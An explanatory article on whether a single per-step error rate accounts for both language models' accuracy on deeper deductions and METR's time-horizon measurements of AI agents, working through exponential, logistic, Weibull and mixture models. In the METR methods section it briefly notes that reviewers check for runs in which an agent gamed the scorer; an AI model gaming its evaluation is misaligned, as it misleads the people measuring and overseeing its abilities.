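# Can one error rate per step explain both deduction depth and AI agent task horizons?

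## The two curves and the idea that one error rate explains both

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, become less reliable on longer tasks. Researchers have measured this decline in two ways. Some give a model logic problems that need more and more inferences, and count the right answers. Others study AI agents, which are language models with tools that let them run commands and act on the results. The best-known measurements of agents come from METR, a research non-profit that compares an agent's success on a task with the time the task takes a skilled person. Both methods produce a downward-sloping curve. The simplest explanation for both curves is that every step carries a fixed chance of a mistake that ruins the result, so tasks with more steps fail more often.

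The per-step error rate (ε) is the probability that a model makes a fatal mistake on one step, given that all earlier steps were right. The step accuracy is p = 1 − ε. The number of steps (N) is how many inferences or actions must all be right for the final result to be right. If ε is the same at every step, the probability of success falls exponentially as N grows.

### Accuracy by depth

Here is a small deduction problem in mostly invented words, so that a model cannot answer it from memory:

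> Mira is a blicket. Every blicket is a dax. Every dax is a toma. Every toma is a wug. No wug is green.

Deduction depth (d) is the length of the longest chain of dependent inferences from premises to conclusion. From the same premises, answering "Is Mira a dax?" takes one inference (d = 1), while answering "Is Mira green?" takes four (d = 4): Mira is a dax, therefore a toma, therefore a wug, therefore not green.

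In this example, depth equals the number of inferences because the proof runs in a single line, but a branching proof has more inferences than its depth. Suppose that anything that is both a wug and a fep is heavy, and that it takes three inferences to show that Mira is a wug and another three to show that Mira is a fep. The proof that Mira is heavy then has seven inferences but a depth of four, the length of its longest chain. A proof that splits in two at every level has 1,023 inferences at a depth of only ten. An error rate per inference applies to all 1,023, so an estimate of ε from a curve depends heavily on the shape of the proofs.

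An accuracy-by-depth curve plots the share of such problems that a model answers correctly against depth, with many problems at each depth. Random guessing averages 50% on yes-or-no questions, so a curve that levels off there is no evidence that the model has become better at long proofs. A model can also reach the right answer through a wrong inference, so some experimenters check the whole proof.

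### How METR measures a time horizon

An agent's work on software does not divide into countable inferences, so METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, and the suite has since grown to 228.

The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each one. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data between two formats, which requires inferring the rules from examples, takes just under an hour. Speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom GPU code takes eight hours.

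METR usually sets a task's length (t) by timing people. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. There is less timing data than the plot might suggest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a task typically gets about four human attempts, and that METR relies on an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks because it has no usable timings for them. The people timed are also new to the code. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on METR's own repositories, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code.

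To test an AI agent, METR connects a language model to a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages the exchange between it and the computer. The agent makes six independent runs at each task, and each run has a limit on time and on the amount of text. METR scores every run as a pass or a fail. If a task yields a continuous score, METR counts any score below human performance as a failure. Reviewers then look for runs in which the agent gamed the scorer.

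For each model METR fits a logistic curve to these passes and failures:

success = 1 / (1 + (t/T50)^β)

T50, the 50% time horizon, is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. The slope (β) determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. T80 is the length at which the chance is 80%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 paper, T50 was 59 minutes and T80 was about 15 minutes. The curve's S-shape is an assumption borrowed from the statistics of school testing, and another shape could in principle fit the data better.

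In the last and most famous step, METR plots each model's T50 on a logarithmic scale against its release date, so a straight line means exponential growth.

T50 measures how hard a task the agent can manage, though many readers take it for the time an agent can work alone. In a later note for METR, one of the 2025 paper's main authors describes it as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. The agent's own working time is usually much shorter. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that successful agents work several times faster than humans, partly because they often write in one go what a person would write and rewrite.

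METR also requires a single task to be a coherent piece of work that nobody could trivially split into independent parts. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as a thousand one-hour tasks, since a thousand people could take one each. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

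### Where horizons stand

Nguyen and Fithian put the horizon of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about four minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was close to an hour in early 2025, GPT-5's reached 2 hours 17 minutes that August, and Claude Opus 4.5's reached 4 hours 49 minutes in November. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which followed in February 2026.

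The 2025 paper put the doubling time at 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. It also suggested that growth may have sped up in 2024, and later estimates support this. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) calculated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the 2026 data, found that growth rose from threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold, which is a doubling roughly every three and a half months. Together, the recent fits suggest a doubling time of about four months.

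Horizons for individual models are much less certain than the trend. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the one for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, says this is because the suite has few very long tasks, their lengths are more often guesses, and the best models now solve nearly everything. Since 8 May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the plot, it has warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. Small choices in the analysis now matter too. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones.

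An outside check, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It carried the uncertainty in the human timings through the whole calculation, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant. But a systematic error in the timings as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The stable doubling times are reassuring about the trend over the years, which METR set out to measure, but less so for a theory of errors per step, which has to explain how one model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A timing error that grows with task length could leave the doubling time almost unchanged and still change the shape of that curve.

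METR has since moved towards harder tasks. Its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, summarised in METR (2026), used five tasks chosen to show whether the model would speed up AI research. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an updated plot in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The models did worse on tasks that call for judgment than on coding. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Such tasks help to show what agents cannot yet do, but they are hard to use for studying error rates because there is no natural pass mark for the quality of a design.

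### Failure as a matter of survival

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, such as patients, light bulbs or atoms. A survival curve shows the share still going at each age. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of time, given no failure so far. An old car's hazard rate rises as it ages, while a new restaurant's tends to fall after the first few years. A radioactive atom's hazard rate never changes, which is why radioactive material has a half-life.

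For AI systems, length of work replaces age, and is measured in steps or in the minutes a human would need. The constant-hazard model assumes that a system, like a radioactive atom, is as likely to fail in the next unit of length at the start of a task as near the end. The half-life is then the length at which the success rate has fallen to 50%.

Reading METR's results as a survival curve assumes that a one-hour task is about as hard as the first hour of an eight-hour task. METR gives an agent many different tasks of different lengths and records only whether each attempt passes or fails, not when the agent went wrong. The assumption is safer in deduction experiments, because an experimenter can make the short problem by cutting the long one short, as with Mira.

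The idea that errors compound became prominent in 2023, when Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied it to text generation. He argued in talks that a language model risks leaving the set of acceptable answers with each word or word fragment it writes, so long answers almost surely go wrong. The argument assumes that the risks are independent and that mistakes can't be corrected, and critics doubted both assumptions. Nouha Dziri and colleagues, in *Faith and Fate* (2023), brought the idea closer to deduction. They represented problems such as long multiplication and logic-grid puzzles as graphs of dependent computations, found that accuracy collapsed as the graphs grew, and argued mathematically that errors should accumulate exponentially under certain assumptions.

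The philosopher Toby Ord applied this idea to agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. T50 is then the agent's half-life. This would explain why an agent that manages an eight-hour task can't necessarily manage sixteen hours by doing two such tasks in a row, since it has to succeed at both. Ord judged that an exponential curve fitted the 2025 data roughly as well as METR's logistic one, but later work revised that judgment.

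In Ord's model, the chance of success depends only on the total length of the work, so getting a thousand one-hour problems all right is as hard as completing one thousand-hour task. METR's definition of a task excludes such bundles, so its suite lacks the long work for which independent risks would be most natural, and consists more of work in which each stage depends on what the agent remembers of the last. A constant hazard in METR's data would therefore be more surprising than one across a set of separate problems.

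### What a single rate would require

One error rate can explain both curves only if three conditions hold. First, the curves must have the same shape, with success falling exponentially as the number of steps grows in deduction and as tasks get longer for agents. Ord points out that an exponential curve, like a logistic one, looks S-shaped when lengths are plotted on a logarithmic scale, as they are in METR's charts, so only a formal comparison of fits can tell the two apart.

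Within each setting, the error rate must also stay the same from step to step and from problem to problem. There is already reason to doubt that it stays the same across problems. Kwa and colleagues found that tasks that take humans the same amount of time vary widely in difficulty for models. They also scored tasks on a 16-point scale for "messiness", such as unclear feedback or a novel situation. Each additional point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than task length alone would predict. The differences between domains are far larger. In follow-up work, METR found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

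Finally, a deduction experiment gives an error rate per inference, while METR's data give one per minute of human work. These can be the same quantity only if a minute of human work always contains about the same number of steps for the machine. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis shows how this could fail. They estimated how difficulty for AI systems grows with human time without fixing the shape of the relationship in advance, and found that it hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks in the suite, although the longer tasks take a person fifteen times as long.

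## What a constant error rate per step predicts

Suppose a language model gets each step of a proof right 99% of the time. It then gets two steps in a row right about 98% of the time (0.99 × 0.99), and ten in a row about 90% of the time. For N steps,

success = p^N = (1 − ε)^N

The formula assumes that the result needs all N steps, that nothing repairs a mistake, that the error rate is the same at every step, and that errors are independent, so one step's outcome doesn't change the odds of an error at the next.

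Multiplying the step accuracies doesn't require the steps to be independent. Since ε is the chance of a fatal mistake given that all earlier steps were right, the product follows from the chain rule of probability. Independence does matter when step accuracy is measured without that condition. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) counts a step as correct if its update is right, even if an earlier step was wrong. If earlier errors make later ones more likely, this measure is lower than p, and raising it to the power N underestimates success.

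ε counts only mistakes that are never repaired, so the formula can hold even for agents, which can run their code, read the error message and try again. If an agent makes a mistake at 5% of steps and repairs four in five of them, ε is 1% and the formula still holds. It fails when the chance of a repair changes during a task or from one task to another.

It is hard to tell from failed runs alone how often agents repair their mistakes. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had the language model Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the run had contradicted the mistake before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. But the sample excluded any run in which an agent caught its mistake and went on to succeed.

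Wang and colleagues also distinguish the steps a task requires from the steps an agent takes, since an agent that fails repeatedly can take eighty steps on a task that requires twenty. N has to be the number of steps required. An experimenter who counts the steps in the transcripts instead will find that longer runs fail more often, partly because repeated failures add steps to a run.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". That is a fair description of how to use p^N, since its predictions are precise enough to be proved wrong.

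For small error rates, the success rate (1 − ε)^N is close to e^(−εN). *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves that it is never more than e^(−εN), because ln(1 − ε) is never more than −ε. With ε = 1% and 69 steps, the two values are 49.98% and 50.2%. With ε = 20% and five steps, they are 33% and 37%. When errors are rare, success depends almost entirely on the product εN, so a model with half the error rate does about as well on a problem twice as long.

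### Horizons in steps

To find the number of steps at which success has fallen to some level s, set p^H = s and take logarithms of both sides:

H_s = ln s / ln p

Sinha and colleagues state this as their Proposition 1, with the answer rounded up to a whole step. Setting s = 0.5 gives the half-life in steps, which is about 0.69/ε for small ε.

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
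|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Halving the error rate from 1% to 0.5% doubles every horizon in the table. The same gain in percentage points therefore lengthens the horizons far more when accuracy is already high. Going from 99.0% to 99.1% adds about eight steps to the half-life, while going from 99.8% to 99.9% adds about 347.

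Sinha and colleagues use this to reconcile two impressions of AI progress, that scores on short questions are levelling off and that METR's horizons keep doubling. If the half-life starts at one step and doubles every period, the step accuracy after t periods is 2^(−1/2^t). Accuracy rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%, and reaches 99.93% after ten doublings. The first doubling requires a gain of 21 percentage points and the tenth requires less than 0.07 percentage points, so the later progress would barely show on a test of single steps.

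The algebra is right, but it doesn't show how hard the gains in accuracy are to get. At that stage, a rise of only 0.07 points means removing half of the remaining errors. Whether the tenth halving takes more work than the first is an empirical question. Sinha and colleagues offer the derivation as an illustration, and their experiments show step accuracy falling during long runs.

The same arithmetic makes it hard to predict a horizon from a test of single steps. In 1,000 steps, a model with 99.9% accuracy makes one error on average and a model with 99.8% accuracy makes two. The more accurate model could easily make more errors by chance, even though its half-life is twice as long. Long chains are much better for measuring small error rates, provided the rate is constant along them.

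### Horizons in human time

For METR's tasks, the constant-hazard model needs a continuous measure of length. Take a task of length t and cut it into m equal slices. If λ is the hazard rate per minute, the chance of failing in one slice is about λt/m, and the chance of surviving all of them is (1 − λt/m)^m. As the slices get thinner this approaches e^(−λt). With the half-life T50 = ln 2/λ, that becomes

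success = 2^(−t/T50)

How a task is divided into smaller pieces does not change its predicted chance of success. As Ord points out, an hour's work can be treated as a single task, as six ten-minute tasks, or as a twenty-minute task plus forty one-minute tasks, with the same result. Doubling the length squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds 70% of the time at one length succeeds 49% of the time at twice that length.

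The ratios between horizons are also fixed:

T_s / T50 = ln s / ln 0.5

T80 is therefore 0.32 of T50, T90 about 1/7 and T99 about 1/69. The same 69 appears in the table above because a step with 99% accuracy is a task of length T99, and 69 such steps make one half-life.

For an agent with a T50 of two hours, the model predicts a T80 of 39 minutes, a T90 of 18 minutes and a T99 of 1 minute 44 seconds. The T99 is hard to check, and any quoted T99 is calculated from an assumed curve. METR publishes no 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

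T80 is easier to check. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a constant hazard predicts a T80 of 19 minutes, and METR estimated 15. Ord considered the difference within the margin of error. The data are so noisy that only a much larger gap would have counted against the constant-hazard model.

The fixed ratios between time horizons translate into fixed delays if horizons keep growing at the rate METR measured. METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. At that pace, T80 reaches any given length about seven months after T50 does, T90 about a year after, and T99 a little over two years after. Ord originally estimated these delays at roughly one, two and four years, based on a doubling time of seven months.

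Kwa and colleagues found that the doubling time of T80 was within a day of T50's. A constant hazard requires the two to match, because it fixes the ratio between the horizons. But Ord notes that halving the hazard at every point of a task doubles every horizon whatever the shape of the survival curve, because it stretches the whole curve sideways. Only a proportional change in the hazard stretches all the horizons equally. The matching trends therefore suggest that newer models have a proportionally lower hazard throughout a task, but they are not evidence that the hazard is constant.

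### The shape on METR's charts

An exponential decay curve plotted on a linear time axis falls fastest at the start and then flattens out. On the logarithmic time axis of METR's charts, where each doubling of task length takes up the same distance, it is S-shaped and close to the logistic curve.

| Task length | Constant hazard | Logistic curve, β = 1.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 of T50 | 92% | 95% |
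| 1/4 of T50 | 84% | 87% |
| 1/2 of T50 | 71% | 72% |
| T50 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 × T50 | 25% | 28% |
| 4 × T50 | 6% | 13% |
| 8 × T50 | 0.4% | 5% |

The important difference is that METR's curve has two adjustable parameters, T50 and β, while the exponential has only T50. A better or worse agent therefore moves the exponential curve right or left without changing its shape. Ord counts this simplicity in the exponential's favour. It also makes the model easier to refute, because the slope is fixed in advance rather than fitted to the data.

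To find that slope, let x be the number of doublings above T50, so that t/T50 = 2^x. The constant-hazard curve is then 2^(−2^x). Its slope at x = 0 is −½(ln 2)², or −0.24, which means that success falls at a rate of 24 percentage points per doubling of task length. The logistic curve in the same notation is 1/(1 + 2^(βx)), and its slope at x = 0 is −β(ln 2)/4. The two are equal when

β = 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39

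This is the β in the table. The curves nearly coincide around T50 but diverge on long tasks. At eight times T50, the logistic curve predicts a one in 20 chance of success, while the exponential predicts one in 250. Long tasks are therefore best for telling the curves apart, but METR's suite has few of them.

A logistic curve fitted to an agent with a truly constant hazard needn't give a β of exactly 1.39, because the match is exact only at T50. For a logistic curve, as Zhao (2026) notes in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, T80/T50 equals 4^(−1/β). Setting this to the exponential's 0.32 gives a β of 1.22, while matching the length at which success has fallen to 20% gives 1.65. The fitted value will depend on which lengths the task suite covers, but it should not drop to 1 or below except by chance, because on a plot of log-odds of success against log task length, the constant-hazard curve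 is steeper at every length than a logistic curve with β = 1.

METR's fitted coefficient can't be compared directly with β. METR fits its curve to the base-2 logarithm of human time, which makes the coefficient smaller than β. Zhao converts the coefficient to β by dividing its absolute value by ln 2, so the predicted β of 1.39 corresponds to a coefficient of 0.96 in absolute value.

The Weibull model, 2^(−(t/T50)^k), lets the hazard rise or fall and contains the constant hazard as the case k = 1. Its slope at T50 is k times the exponential's. The logistic curve that matches it there therefore has

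β = (2 ln 2)k ≈ 1.39k

This lets us convert between analyses that report β and those that report k. A β of 1 corresponds to a k of about 0.72, which means the hazard declines as tasks get longer. This decline describes the curve for the whole set of tasks, and the hazard within each task may behave differently.

### Depth and the number of steps

Everything so far has used the number of steps, but deduction experiments usually report depth. For a single line of inferences like the one about Mira the two are equal, and with p = 0.99 success is still 91% at depth 9. In a proof that splits in two at every level,

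N = 2^d − 1

and the same step accuracy gives a very different curve.

| Depth | Inferences in a branching proof | Success if the proof branches | Success in a single line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% | 97% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 95% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 93% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 91% |

The model's error rate is 1% per inference at every depth, but the number of inferences doubles with each level. Someone who saw only the depths and the third column might wrongly conclude that the model can reason up to about five levels and no further.

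Halving ε doubles the number of steps at which success is 50%, but it adds only one level to the depth at which a branching proof succeeds half the time. That depth is about 6.1 when ε is 1%, 7.1 when it is 0.5%, and 9.4 when it is 0.1%. An improvement that looks exponential on METR's chart would therefore be a slow, steady increase in proof depth.

When the number of inferences doubles with every level, depth is in effect the logarithm of the amount of work, just as the horizontal axis of METR's charts is the logarithm of human time. Under a constant error rate, accuracy against depth then has the same S-shape as an agent's success against log time, and accuracy falls by about 24 points per level near the middle. The curves from a branching deduction test and from METR's suite could therefore look alike even if their error rates were unrelated. A test made of proofs that don't branch would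 give a plain exponential decline, with no flat stretch at the start.

Real benchmarks fall between the two extremes. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) uses generated problems in Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and logical rules. The proof of a provable query needs every rule and fact in its program. The median problem has 3 rules at depth 2, 95 at depth 10, 666 at depth 16 and about 2,424 at depth 22. From depth 10 to depth 22, depth increases by a factor of 2.2 and the number of rules by a factor of 25. The number of rules grows by about 31% per level, which is exponential but well short of doubling.

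*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) defines a problem's average parallelism as the number of nodes in its graph of computations divided by the graph's depth. If two problems have equal depth, the one with higher average parallelism requires more computations, so under a constant error rate it should fail more often. In the paper's tests, accuracy fell as average parallelism rose, though that alone can't show that the error rate per computation stayed the same.

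### Right answers from failed chains

The formula p^N gives the chance that every step is right. If a broken chain on a yes-or-no question ends in a guess, half of the failures turn into correct answers:

accuracy = p^N + ½(1 − p^N) = ½ + ½p^N

With two equally likely options, accuracy levels off at 50%, and the half-life is the number of steps at which accuracy falls to 75%. With m equally likely options, accuracy levels off at 1/m and the formula becomes 1/m + (1 − 1/m)p^N, where p is the chance of getting each step right and N is the number of steps.

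Leaving out this correction, or confusing depth with steps, can greatly change an estimate of ε. In the Prolog test, GPT-5.5 answered 67% of the questions correctly at depth 20, where the median problem has 1,820 rules. Correcting for guessing gives p^N = 0.34. This makes ε about 0.06% if each rule is a step, but about 5%, nearly ninety times as high, if each level of depth is a step. The median problem also has 4,855 facts, and counting each look-up of a fact as another step would cut the 0.06% estimate to about a quarter of its value.

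Models that can no longer follow a deduction don't necessarily guess at random, either. Al-Negheimish and colleagues found that many models increasingly answered "unprovable" as the problems grew. Half of the questions at each depth were provable, so a model that always answers "unprovable" still scores 50% overall, and the correction for guessing works for the combined score. It fails for each half separately, because such a model scores 0% on the provable questions and 100% on the unprovable ones. The unprovable questions may also need fewer steps. A conventional Prolog solver can stop at the first missing fact, and at depth 22 its search record was little more than a third as long for unprovable queries as for provable ones.

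Some questions call for a different correction. Imagine a list of instructions that either press a light switch or leave it alone, followed by the question whether the light is on. One misread instruction makes the answer wrong, but a second one makes it right again. If s is the chance of being right after some number of steps, then after one more step it is (1 − ε)s + ε(1 − s). The lead over chance, s − ½, shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε each time. Starting from certainty,

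accuracy = ½(1 + (1 − 2ε)^N)

With ε = 1% and 69 steps, the chance that every step is correct, p^N, is 50%. Accuracy is 75% if failed chains end in a guess and 62% if errors flip the answer. Accuracy falls toward 50% in both cases, but its margin over chance halves every 34 steps with flips and every 69 with guessing. Using the guessing formula on a task where errors flip the answer will therefore overestimate ε by a factor of about two.

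Both the flipping formula and p^N are special cases of a result in Dziri and colleagues. They suppose that a calculation that has gone wrong has at most a chance c of landing back on the right value at the next step. This gives an upper limit on accuracy. If the chance is exactly c each time, the limit becomes an equation:

accuracy = (c + ε(1 − ε − c)^N) / (c + ε)

Setting c to zero gives p^N, and setting c equal to ε gives the flipping formula. For values of c in between, accuracy levels off at c/(c + ε). Dziri and colleagues argue that c should be tiny when there are many possible wrong values, as in arithmetic, so accuracy falls almost to zero.

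Their data show that models can also reach right answers without lucky returns. When they tested multiplication of four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size the model had not seen in training, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one error in the working. They suspect the models had memorised many products from their training data and could produce the result without the intermediate steps. No formula based on ε alone can correct for that.

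## Other ways of failing and the curves they produce

The constant-hazard model assumes that all tasks share one error rate and that the rate stays the same from the first step to the last. Either assumption can fail, and the curve may not show which one has, because quite different mechanisms can produce the same curve. Some large departures from a single error rate still produce an exact exponential.

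### Tasks with different error rates

Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI agent. METR's logistic fit treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard, as Jonas Moss points out in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. Suppose an agent's tasks come in two kinds, equally common at every length. The agent has a constant hazard on each kind, with a half-life of 30 minutes on the hard kind and four hours on the easy kind.

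| Task length | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | Average | Constant hazard with the same T50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 50% | 92% | 71% | 75% |
| 1 hour | 25% | 84% | 55% | 56% |
| 2 hours | 6% | 71% | 38% | 32% |
| 4 hours | 0.4% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 8 hours | 0.002% | 25% | 12.5% | 1% |

The average success rate falls to 50% at a task length of 72 minutes. An agent with the same T50 but a single constant hazard would do slightly better on short tasks and far worse on long ones.

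The hazard rate calculated from the average falls from 1.3% per minute at the start to 0.75% after an hour and 0.3% after four hours, even though the agent's hazard rate doesn't fall during any individual task. The average rate falls because the agent fails the hard tasks early, so almost all the successes at four hours come from easy ones. Someone who saw only the average might wrongly conclude that the agent becomes more reliable as it works.

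In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) studies this winnowing in general. The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have already lasted a long time, such as books in print for centuries, to last longer still. Ord shows that a mixture of things with different constant hazards is enough to produce the effect, so a popular explanation, that such things grow more robust with age, isn't needed. For example, a lump of several radioactive isotopes decays more and more slowly, although no isotope's own rate changes. The mixture's hazard starts at the average of the rates and falls towards the lowest. *A new lifetime model with decreasing failure rate* (2010) credits Proschan with proving in 1963 that mixtures of constant failure rates always have a declining failure rate.

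With one particular spread of rates, the average is exactly METR's logistic curve with β = 1. Let each task have its own hazard rate λ, and let the rates follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/τ, so that low rates are common and high ones increasingly rare. A task of length t succeeds with probability e^(−λt), and the average over all tasks is

∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) · τe^(−τλ) dλ = τ/(τ + t) = 1/(1 + t/τ)

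This equals 50% when t = τ, so τ is T50 and

success = 1/(1 + t/T50)

The median task in this mixture has a half-life of exactly T50, but half-lives vary widely. If T50 is one hour, a tenth of the tasks have half-lives below 18 minutes and another tenth above six and a half hours.

A narrower spread of rates brings the curve closer to an exponential. For rates that follow a gamma distribution, a family that includes the exponential distribution, *Nonparametric Bayesian Lomax delegate racing for survival analysis with competing risks* (2018) gives the hazard as r/(t + b), where b sets the time scale and a larger r means a narrower spread relative to the mean. If the standard deviation of the rates is half their mean (r = 4), T80 is 0.30 times T50, close to the 0.32 for a constant hazard. But on tasks eight times as long as T50, the agent succeeds 2.5% of the time, compared with 0.4% under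 a constant hazard. Moderate differences in error rate between tasks therefore show up clearly only on very long tasks.

Zhao shows that a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce any logistic curve with β of 1 or less and any Weibull curve with k of 1 or less, if the hazards vary across tasks in the right way. The mixture can't produce a steeper curve of either type, because that would require its overall hazard to rise at some point, and it never does. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard, but a Weibull curve fitted to the results had a k of 0.53.

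Tasks with different constant hazards can make it look as if an agent's hazard falls during a task, as Ord warned in a footnote to the half-life paper. This weakens his later reading of METR's data. In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he abandoned the constant hazard because Weibull fits gave a k below 1 for every model, which he took to mean that the hazard does fall during a task.

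Averaging over people has a similar effect. The people who attempted METR's tasks succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on tasks of twelve hours. A constant hazard predicts only 0.4% for the longer tasks. (Ord's paper gives 6.25% because it halves the success rate each time task length doubles, but a constant hazard requires squaring the rate.) Ord suggests that people may be better than agents at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the curve may combine people of different ability.

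These results assume the same mix of hard and easy tasks at every length. If all the 30-minute tasks in the two-kind example were hard and all the four-hour tasks were easy, the agent would succeed half the time at both lengths, and the curve would look flat between them. METR's original suite combines three benchmarks that cover different ranges of length, so the mix may well change with task length.

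### When the hardest step decides

The AI researcher Jacob Hilton derived the same β = 1 curve differently in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*. A longer task has more steps, so it is more likely to include an especially hard one. Hilton's model approximates the difficulty of the whole task by that of its hardest step.

To turn this into a formula, draw n_T random numbers for the task and n_M for the AI model, all from the same distribution. The model completes the task if its highest number beats the task's highest number. Each of the n_M + n_T numbers is equally likely to be the highest of all, so the chance that the highest belongs to the model is

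success = n_M/(n_M + n_T)

If n_T is proportional to task length t, this becomes 1/(1 + t/T50), where T50 is the length at which n_T equals n_M. Doubling the length then halves the odds of success. At twice T50 the odds are 1 to 2, so the success rate is 33%, compared with 25% under a constant hazard.

The formula fixes β at 1 and leaves only T50 to fit, so it is as simple as the exponential. Hilton found that most slopes fitted to METR's data were a little below the predicted 1, and suggested that noisy measurements of task length had flattened them.

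The formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use to rank players in games such as chess. Each player has a strength, and the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two strengths. Hilton took the random draws from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), which reports that an AI player with twice its opponent's computing power wins the board game Hex about two thirds of the time, as the formula predicts. This is good evidence for the formula in contests between two players, but a programming task isn't obviously like an opponent.

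Hilton's model matches the mixture of rates because it also averages over a varying error rate. If all the numbers are uniform between 0 and 1 and the model's highest is u, each of the task's n_T numbers has a chance u of falling below it. The model therefore succeeds with probability u^(n_T), which is p^N with u as the success rate per step and n_T as the number of steps. If u were fixed, this would give an exponential curve. But u is the highest of n_M random draws, so the hazard per step, −ln u, follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/n_M. Averaging over it gives the same integral as before, and hence the logistic curve, except that the variation is in the model's highest number rather than between tasks.

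Ord liked the idea of random difficulties but replied to Hilton that comparing only the highest numbers was odd. He thought it more natural for an agent to face steps of varying difficulty one by one and have to pass them all. The chance of success is then the product p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N, where each p is a random number that depends on the agent's skill. Ord wasn't sure what curve this would produce.

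If the difficulty of each step is independent of the others, the curve is still exponential, because the average of a product of independent numbers is the product of their averages. Suppose that nine steps in ten always succeed and the tenth has a 90% chance of success. The average step accuracy is then 99%, and the average success rate over many tasks of 69 steps is 50%, the same as if every step had an accuracy of 99%. The curve stops being exponential when the steps of one task tend to be hard together, as they might if the whole task involves an unfamiliar programming language.

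Hilton acknowledged that the constant-hazard model doesn't account for recovery from small errors, and that the Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow an agent to fail at a step easier than the hardest one. The second criticism is sound, but the first doesn't apply to ε, which counts only unrepaired mistakes. Hilton expected the ideal model to combine the two, with longer tasks having both more steps and harder ones, but thought the data too noisy to fit the extra parameters. Ord called the constant hazard a null hypothesis and expected another model to beat it eventually.

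### Errors that lead to more errors

Mixtures of constant hazards make the hazard appear to fall. Self-conditioning could instead make the hazard rise. This is a model's tendency to make more errors when its context already contains its own errors, and Sinha and colleagues found it in controlled runs.

Self-conditioning affects success only if a run can still succeed after some errors. If the first error always ruined the result, later errors could do no further damage. But when a run can still succeed, minor slips such as a misleading comment in the code or a wrong note about what a function does can build up and raise the hazard.

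Suppose that an agent makes a minor slip every ten minutes, and that each slip adds 0.1 percentage points per minute to its hazard. The hazard then grows in proportion to the time worked, t, and the total hazard up to time t grows with t². This gives

success = 2^(−(t/T50)²)

which is the Weibull model with k = 2. With these numbers T50 is about two hours. The agent succeeds 84% of the time on one-hour tasks but only 6% of the time on four-hour tasks.

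| Task length | Logistic curve with β = 1 | Constant hazard | Rising hazard, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 of T50 | 89% | 92% | 99% |
| 1/4 of T50 | 80% | 84% | 96% |
| 1/2 of T50 | 67% | 71% | 84% |
| T50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
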